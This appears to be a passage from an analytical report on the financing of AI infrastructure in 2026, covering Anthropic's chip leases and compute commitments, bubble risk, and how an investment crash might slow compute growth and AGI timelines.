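This history is strong evidence against using investment to predict when a technology will arrive. The executives in the first table knew the technology well, and their companies backed the forecasts with billions of dollars. They were right that cars would drive themselves but badly wrong about when. AI companies' spending could likewise reflect a sound belief about what AI will eventually do but a poor estimate of how long it will take.

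General AI differs from autonomous driving most in how soon it earns money. A model can be worth paying for even if it fails on a third of coding tasks, but no company could sell rides in a taxi that crashes on one trip in a thousand. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, while Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion.

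The required success rate depends on the cost of errors. If a success is worth V and a failure costs C, an automated service breaks even when its success rate is:

C ÷ (V + C)

Suppose a correct piece of code is worth $50 and finding and discarding a bad one costs $5. A coding service then breaks even at a success rate of 9%. If a taxi ride earns $5 and a serious crash costs $5 million, a driverless taxi service breaks even when 99.9999% of rides avoid a serious crash.

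Companies can sometimes lower C by having the machine stop and signal for help. Waymo's cars in California needed remote assistance about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026, far more often than they crashed. Most of these failures caused a short delay and took some staff time. An AI agent can do the same when it detects that it is stuck and a person is available.

When neither condition holds, agents may repeat the pattern of driverless cars. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), suggested that an agent may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If T is its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, then its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). An agent with a ten-hour time horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes. Reaching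 99% on ten-hour tasks would require a time horizon 69 times as long, which is about six doublings, or three years if it doubles every six months. This is a rough guide, because real failures cluster in particular kinds of task. But it suggests that impressive demonstrations could precede dependable unsupervised work by years, even if progress stays fast.

The delay would matter most in areas such as medicine, critical infrastructure and robotics, where mistakes can injure people and regulators may demand long trials. Robotics companies, like driverless car companies, would also have to pay for each machine. AI research is closer to coding. A failed experiment usually wastes some compute and hurts nobody, and a lab can run many attempts and keep the best. AI could therefore speed up the development of better AI well before hospitals trust it to work unsupervised.

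## How the spending is financed, and whether it is a bubble

An investment boom is a bubble if it doesn't later bring in enough income to justify its cost. Most of the driverless-car programs didn't earn that much. AI companies already have large revenues, so whether their boom is a bubble depends on whether revenue can catch up with spending.

People use the word "bubble" to mean either overvalued shares, where investors pay more than the company's future profits will be worth, or overbuilt capacity, where companies install more chips and buildings than customers will pay enough to use. A company can have a fully booked, profitable data center and still have shares that cost twice what they should.

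Share prices can collapse while demand for chips stays strong. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% in the week ending November 20, 2026, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Nvidia's shares fell 23%, although the company had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Some of the fall is explained by the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive amid a personal scandal. The board reinstated him the following Monday.

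### Where the money comes from

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centers mostly with cash from their own operations, but little of that cash is now left after capital expenditure. This remainder, called free cash flow, totaled $62 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the year to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, down 70% from a year earlier. In the year to June 2026, it was $151 billion. The later total replaces the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, so the four companies' free cash flow was $88 billion lower in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter a year earlier.

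Cash flow was negative that quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Some of the strain may be temporary, since Alphabet also had to pay a European fine and build up stocks of AI chip systems for sale. Microsoft is in better shape. Its cash flow comfortably beat expectations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to use its savings or raise outside money, most simply by selling bonds. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about two-fifths of Vanguard's estimate of hyperscaler capex for the year.

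Companies also borrow through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market. They also lease buildings or chips from owners who borrow against the promised rent. Suppliers sometimes invest in a customer or guarantee its payments. Younger companies sell shares as well. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

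Many of these promises, such as leases on unfinished data centers, don't yet count as debt in a company's accounts. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion.

### How Anthropic financed $34.5 billion of chips

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue was then less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic financed the investment.

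A separate company, AI XPV Platform, buys over a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders led by Apollo-managed funds, with Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion to finance the purchase. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans, and if the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the chips. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt stays roughly in line with the chips that secure it.

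The debt has three tranches, or slices, with different places in the queue for repayment.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom guarantees the senior tranches because it profits when Google's chips sell. If Anthropic defaults, as much as $34.5 billion could be outstanding, and Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. In a sale, the senior lenders receive the proceeds first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, reportedly up to $29 billion. The junior lenders get whatever the sale raises beyond the senior debt.

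| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0 | $0 | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $0 | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

Actual losses should be smaller, because Anthropic will have repaid some of the debt before the lenders release the last of the money.

The A2 loans would cost about $660 million more a year in interest at the junior tranche's rate. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because A2 lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid before the junior lenders.

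The guarantee protects lenders well if only Anthropic fails, but less well if demand for AI slumps, which is when Anthropic would be most likely to default. Used chips would then sell for little, and Broadcom would have to pay the most just as its own sales were falling.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, pays 7.75% interest, so lenders evidently see some risk even with Google's support.

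Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Later deals support this, including a preliminary $36 billion financing, reported by Forkast, that follows the same pattern as the first. But easy borrowing shows only that lenders expect to be repaid, and here it may be Broadcom or Google that repays them.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports put Anthropic's compute commitments between about $518 billion and $900 billion. The best figure is the latest, from the November 10, 2026, amendment to its stock-market filing. The amendment lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

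The lowest total, the sum of six partners' contracts, comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Three of the contracts soon grew. The later figures below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and, for SpaceX, from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

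| Partner | September draft | October or November filing |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | |
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $84.5 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion |
| AMD | over $20 billion | |
| Total | about $518 billion | |

These increases explain only about $60 billion of the gap. The rest probably comes from leases and suppliers outside the six contracts.

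Reporters who read the first public filing in October also added up different parts of it. Forlini combined $417 billion of contracts with $125–150 billion of extra Google chip capacity. Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The November totals may also be incomplete, since Sean notes that the obligations table left out the extra Google capacity.

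Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum, but it can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not delivered. The first SpaceX deal was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, but either side could end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The price was $1.25 billion a month, so Anthropic was firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at a time.

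Anthropic can easily afford the first year. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, and had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before its share sale. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year, so it needs about 70% more revenue to cover those later bills, before paying any staff.

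Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in that quarter, so its spending commitments are not reckless. But its customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that signed customer contracts for future work came to about $10.8 billion in June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Anthropic has made most of its spending commitments since then.

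### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier gives money to a customer, who uses it to buy the supplier's products. The chipmaker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply it with compute expected to cost over $20 billion. AMD could therefore be funding up to a quarter of its own sale, in effect accepting shares instead of cash for that part.

Investing in a customer can be a sensible way for a supplier to sell chips to a young company. But it makes demand look stronger than it is, because some of the supplier's revenue started out as its own money. It also concentrates risk, since a supplier whose customer fails loses both its investment and its future sales.

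The circular part of Anthropic's financing is fairly small. capefearadvisors found that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025 and had an option to invest up to $5 billion more. The full $13 billion would be about 12% of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Amazon has also offered a credit facility, which becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Most of the $110 billion still has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

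Dependence on a few buyers may be the bigger problem. To justify its capex, Amazon can point to the $578 billion of signed contracts that its cloud division has yet to fulfill. But about 19% of that total is Anthropic's minimum spending, and Anthropic's own customers can leave.

Nvidia has invested in its customers and backed loans for their data centers. It now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support, Croucher reports.

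### What $1 trillion of capex has to earn

The revenue that data centers need depends heavily on how long their chips stay useful. If a project costs K, lasts n years and has to earn a yearly return of r, then:

yearly revenue needed = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) + running costs

Epoch AI's estimates for a typical one-gigawatt site imply that $1 trillion of data centers costs about $24 billion a year to run. In the last row of the table, only the servers and networking, which make up 63% of the cost, wear out after four or six years. Each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents a year, as in Epoch AI's cost estimate.

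| Yearly revenue needed per $1 trillion of capex | Chips last four years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the cost with no return | $274 billion | $190 billion |
| Earn a 10% return | $339 billion | $253 billion |
| Earn a 10% return, with longer-lasting buildings | $271 billion | $217 billion |

The hyperscalers will have spent over $1 trillion on capex in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 and Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate add up to about $90 billion a year, a third to two-fifths of what $1 trillion of capex needs to bring in annually. Advertising, ordinary cloud services and other AI customers must supply the rest. Those businesses are large, and much of the capex was for them. If the two labs' compute spending tripled again, it would cover the last row of the table, but by then the hyperscalers would probably have spent another $1 trillion.

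Chip life also affects reported profit. Companies spread the price of a server over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation, instead of subtracting it all from profit when they buy it. Alphabet generally assumes six years for servers and networking equipment and 7 to 40 years for data centers. It spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking in the third quarter of 2026. Spreading that over six years lowers profit by about $5.6 billion a year, while spreading it over four would lower profit by $8.3 billion a year. The cash has been spent either way, so free cash flow reflects the spending sooner than profit does.

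A chip can still work perfectly but be too old to earn much. If compute per dollar improves 45% a year, a chip sold four years later offers 4.4 times as much compute per dollar, and one sold six years later offers 9.3 times as much. Customers will still rent old chips while chips are scarce, but in a glut, a six-year useful life could prove optimistic.

### Railways and telecoms

Two earlier booms left useful networks behind but ruined many of the investors who paid for them. The investment shares of GDP are approximate, and the AI share is Vanguard's estimate of hyperscaler capex divided by a US GDP of about $32 trillion.

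| | British railways, 1840s | American telecoms, around 2000 | AI data centers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment at its height | About 7% of GDP | About 1.2% of GDP | About 2.4% of GDP so far |
| Main source of money | Shares, which investors paid for in installments | Bonds and loans, some from equipment makers | Operating cash, with fast-growing debt and leases |
| Life of the main assets | Many decades | Decades for fiber, less for electronics | About six years for servers |

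The telecom boom is the closer match for how AI is being financed. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products, much as chipmakers now invest in AI labs. Croucher cites Richmond Fed research on how the telecom spending boom gave way to many bankruptcies. Demand eventually caught up with the networks, but by then many of the companies that built them no longer existed. The hyperscalers are financially much stronger than those companies were, because they have large, profitable businesses besides AI.

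AI investment is riskier than investment in fiber was because its assets don't last as long. Fiber was still usable after five years without customers, but a server left idle that long loses most of its value. Only the buildings, power equipment and cooling, which make up a little over a third of the up-front cost, could still be useful if demand took years to recover.

### The case for a bubble and the case against

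Central banks worry most about the debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that this makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that an AI bust was unlikely to become a financial crisis because companies were not paying for the boom with debt. A year later, companies are relying on debt much more.

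Croucher reports that the European Central Bank's November review cites forecasts that America's largest technology companies could invest about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. The review warns that a boom built on debt can end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. Martin (2026), in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, argued in early November that any reasonable person could see signs of a bubble in the stock market.

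Company heads answer that customers want everything the companies can build. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and told investors "We can fund this plan." He has an interest in saying so, but the European Central Bank also accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept up with expectations so far. Investors disagree about what to do. The technology analyst Dan Ives called the November fall a "panic driven sell-off" and advised against selling. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners would welcome slower spending because he thinks it would prolong the boom.

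Meta's case is less settled because part of its investment depends on savings it has not yet made. The company told investors that its Muse models take a lot of compute to run, and that it expects to make them over ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta says Muse will be profitable once that happens and its revenue has grown.

Computing capacity did not look overbuilt in late 2026, since chips and memory were still scarce. It is harder to judge whether AI shares were overpriced, because their value depends on profits many years away. Investors still wanted AI shares at the right price. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on the day American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

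The risk of overbuilding is greatest for capacity due in 2028 or later. Companies are signing contracts for it now, before they know what demand will be, and many of those contracts require payment whether or not anyone uses the chips.

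## What an investment crash would do to AI progress

An AI crash could mean that share prices fall, that companies stop building data centers, or that a frontier lab runs out of money. A fall in share prices alone would barely affect AI progress, while a long halt in construction could slow it for years.

### When only share prices fall

The Nasdaq 100 fell by more than 5.8% in October 2026, while Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised their spending forecasts (Reuters, *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen*, 2026). Microsoft also signalled that it would keep investing heavily (Kitson, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, 2026). A company that buys chips with revenue from its customers doesn't lose that revenue when its shares fall.

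A company that sells shares to pay for chips is more exposed to a crash. Meta was planning to raise a record $97.5 billion, and investors worried about dilution, where each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. If Meta raised all of it by selling shares, it would have to issue 25% more shares after a 20% fall in the share price. A lower share price also cuts the pay of researchers who hold stock, so labs may have to offer more to keep them.

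Investors may even reward a company for building less. On September 14, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors were beginning to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reports that suppliers' shares fell sharply again in early November, two days after voters rejected data centers in local ballots. These falls reflect investors' expectations and affect compute only if the hyperscalers cut their orders. Croucher therefore suggests watching spending plans, free cash flow and the extra interest that lenders demand on hyperscalers' debt.

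### Compute can grow while spending falls

If companies cut their spending, the chips they already own keep working. The world's stock of compute follows a simple equation:

next year's compute = this year's compute × (1 − retirement rate) + spending × compute per dollar

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, so buyers added about 13 million that year. They spent about $196 billion on chips, or about $1 billion per 68,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose compute per dollar keeps improving by 45% a year and owners retire 10% of the stock each year. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because sales have grown so fast that retirements barely change them, but retirements matter more once sales stop growing.

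In the table's scenarios, spending on chips rose 70% in 2026, to about $333 billion. From 2027 it keeps growing at that rate, stays at $333 billion a year, or falls to half that and stays there.

| Millions of H100-equivalents at the end of the year | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending stays flat | Spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 2027 | 127 | 93 | 70 |
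| 2028 | 314 | 153 | 97 |
| 2029 | 775 | 238 | 138 |

If spending on chips halved, the stock of chips would still nearly triple in three years, but its annual growth would fall from 154% in 2026 to 37% in 2027. For the stock to shrink in 2027, spending would have to fall by almost 90%, or by about 75% if owners retired a quarter of their chips each year.

Once spending settles at any fixed level, the stock's growth rate approaches 45% a year, the rate at which chips improve. A crash could slow that improvement by cutting chip designers' research budgets. If spending halved and compute per dollar stayed at its 2026 level, the stock would reach only 82 million in 2029. But suppliers' large margins leave them room to cut prices. If they halved their prices when spending halved, buyers would get as many chips as if spending had stayed flat.

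The drop would probably also come later than the table shows. Companies have signed multi-year contracts for chips and memory, and a building started in 2026 may not need its servers until late 2027. Construction could therefore stop a year or more before chip deliveries fall much.

### The case for a slowdown

Epoch AI expects slower compute growth to mean fewer or smaller experiments, which would make better algorithms harder to find. A lab short of money would probably cut experiments before final training runs, because it needs new models to sell and the final runs cost comparatively little. Releases could then continue almost normally for some months while research for later models declined. Layoffs would slow research further. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, a lab that dismisses half of them slows down by 29%.

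The most direct estimate of the delay comes from Whitfill and colleagues, whose model makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in compute. They modeled slower compute growth after 2028, not a crash. That slowdown alone added four years to the projected arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time, and seven years for AI that completes them 80% of the time.

A crash delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, in 2030, and one due in 2032 arrives four years late, in 2036.

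Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, with similar slopes in both families. The line flattened a little at the top, which could mean diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that, the delay to week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. They don't consider the test decisive, and two families are limited evidence.

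Continued hiring would only slightly offset a slowdown in compute growth. By one rough calculation, halving compute growth would still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%, even if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year.

The same rule gives a rough delay for each spending path. The next table assumes that frontier labs keep a constant share of the world's compute. It also assumes that, if spending kept growing, the time horizon would double every seven months, which is the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from.

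| End of 2026 to end of 2029 | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending stays flat | Spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 15-fold | 4.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Growth in time horizon | 35-fold | 7.5-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Delay by the end of 2029 | | 16 months | 23 months |

These delays keep growing as long as spending stays low. The model doesn't account for AI agents taking over much of the research. If they do, the delays could be shorter than estimated, although those agents would need chips too.

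### The case for an overhang

A crash could also leave more computing power installed than current demand or methods use. Later developers could quickly exploit this compute overhang. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that companies with enough money and conviction could buy compute "at cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up their own research. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $2.50 to $1, $10 billion would buy 10 billion hours instead of 4 billion.

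Labs could also move chips from customers to research. If a lab splits its compute evenly between the two and a third of customer demand disappears, its research compute can rise by a third. But the lab would lose the revenue that paid for those chips, so this works best for a lab with savings or a rich parent company. Long contracts strengthen the incentive, because a lab that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them may as well run experiments on them.

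A crash would probably do little to speed up the development of methods that need less compute. Tighter budgets might push labs toward these methods, which would become more valuable when funding returned. But labs already have good reason to save compute while chips are scarce, and finding efficient methods itself takes experiments.

Cheap chips would mostly redistribute the world's compute rather than add to it. The five best-resourced labs used about 38% of it at the end of 2025. Suppose their share is the same at the end of 2026, spending then halves, and the surviving labs raise the share to 60% by the end of 2029. Frontier compute would grow 4.3-fold over those three years, compared with 2.7-fold if the share stayed at 38%. That is nearly as much as with flat spending but far less than the 15-fold growth without a crash. An overhang could soften the slowdown considerably, but is unlikely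 to make progress faster than it would have been without a crash.

### Chips compared with fiber-optic cable

The usual precedent for an overhang is the fiber-optic cable left over from the telecom crash of the early 2000s. Companies had laid it because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, noticed at the time that traffic was only doubling each year, Transformer reports. At that rate, traffic takes ten years to grow as much as the companies expected in three. Several of the companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost at least 90% of their peak value.

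The cable could sit unused until demand caught up. Much of its cost had gone into digging and laying ducts, which last for decades, and an owner can replace the fiber inside them fairly cheaply.

An AI chip left idle for ten years would be too old to train frontier models. For Nvidia's V100 and newer designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last known frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A chip bought two years after its design was released therefore has about two years left at the frontier. After that, labs can still use it for small experiments and for serving customers.

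How long the hardware physically survives is less clear. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), cites an unnamed Google architect who estimated that heavily used chips last one to two years, or three at most. Goedecke cites contrary evidence from Amazon and Google. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020, and Google says it runs eight-year-old chips at full utilization. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but their experience is still stronger evidence than one anonymous estimate.

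A working chip can also become too costly to run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a data center short of power will replace old chips, because newer ones earn several times as much from the same electricity. This argument is strong during a boom but weaker after a crash, when there would be fewer new chips to compete for the power. At a typical site, an H100 costs roughly 15 cents an hour to run, including about 10 cents for electricity, so its owner would still do better to leave it on if its rent fell from $2.50 an hour to 20 cents.

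Powered buildings are the closest equivalent to ducts. A developer that took over an empty site would avoid waiting years for construction and a grid connection. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist, told Transformer that AI data centers are poorly suited to other work such as storage, and often far from users. Those drawbacks matter to an owner who wants to convert one, but hardly to an AI developer who wants to fill it with newer chips.

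### If a frontier lab fails

If an AI lab went bankrupt, most of the chips it used would remain available, because cloud companies own them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies could rent the failed lab's capacity to its competitors, much as xAI rented a whole data center to Anthropic. The field would lose the lab's unfinished research and its experienced team, but the loss would be smaller if the researchers moved to labs already working on the same problems.

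The debts are more dangerous. Transformer warns that the loans and contracts between AI companies could turn one failure into several. If Anthropic failed, for example, Amazon would lose a large cloud contract and have less reason to build its next data centers, so construction could halt.

Anthropic could survive a long period without new funding. Its cash and the proceeds of its share sale come to about $213 billion, enough to cover its compute commitments for a little over two years with no revenue, if it had no other costs. A company with less cash could fail much sooner.

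One answer in the forum discussion *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains* estimates how much compute labs could afford without investors. It assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic each reach about $100 billion of yearly revenue with models not much better than those already available. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, each could pay for about five gigawatts, and Meta and Google could fund as much from their other businesses. That would still be substantial growth for OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But the five gigawatts would have to be split between research and serving customers, whereas the trend at the time pointed to a five-gigawatt system for training alone in 2028.

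Governments could also fund AI development. Epoch AI has raised the possibility of an "AI Manhattan Project" with massive upfront spending. Replacing the missing half of the world's chip spending would cost about $167 billion a year.

Chinese developers would probably depend less on American investors, but they have far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. If China's compute kept growing about 2.5-fold a year while spending halved everywhere else, its share would approach 40% by the end of 2029. That would require far more chips than China has obtained so far, so Chinese labs are more likely to narrow the gap than to advance the frontier at its old pace.

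### How far a crash should change forecasts

People who expect AGI soon have debated since 2025 how a burst bubble should affect their forecasts. In October 2025, a skeptic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members work on AI risk, asked how much the popping of an AI financial bubble would change people's minds about near-term AGI. One reply distinguished money as an input to AGI from money as an indicator of it. A crash leaves less money for research, and it may also mean that investors have learned something discouraging.

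The dispute about investment is mostly over timing. A commenter on a post by Todd argued that AI depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field, so a crash would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow progress a lot. But he thought past spending had already secured further growth in compute, so cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances could revive investment before then. The commenter accepted this and became less worried that lower investment would lead to weaker models, which would reduce investment further. Todd also conceded that a crash in share prices now seemed more likely to reduce investment than when he first wrote, because more of the money was borrowed.

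His point about timing fits the long contracts and half-finished buildings of late 2026. It holds less well for a slump that lasts three or four years or begins after companies have borrowed much more.

The disagreement about whether investment indicates AI progress is deeper. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that a bubble shows large language models are not a quick path to AGI, because there would be no bubble if they were. This goes too far, since the same post accepts that AI could transform the economy without its developers capturing the value, and investors could also be right about AGI but a few years too early, as they were with driverless cars. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* asks only that people rethink their case for near-term AGI from the beginning, even if they reach the same conclusion.

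How much a crash should change an AGI forecast depends on how much more likely a crash is if AGI is not close. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, their forecast should stay at 30% if a crash is equally likely either way. It should fall to 18% if a crash is twice as likely when AGI is not coming by then, and to 4% if a crash is ten times as likely. These figures leave out the effect of having less money for research.

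The cause of a crash therefore matters. A collapse that followed a year of disappointing models would be strong evidence against near-term AGI. The sell-off of November 2026 was weak evidence, since Croucher links it to high interest rates, Anthropic's share sale and the turmoil at Nvidia. The reply on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that, to be consistent, anyone who would expect AGI later because of a crash should also have expected it sooner during the boom.
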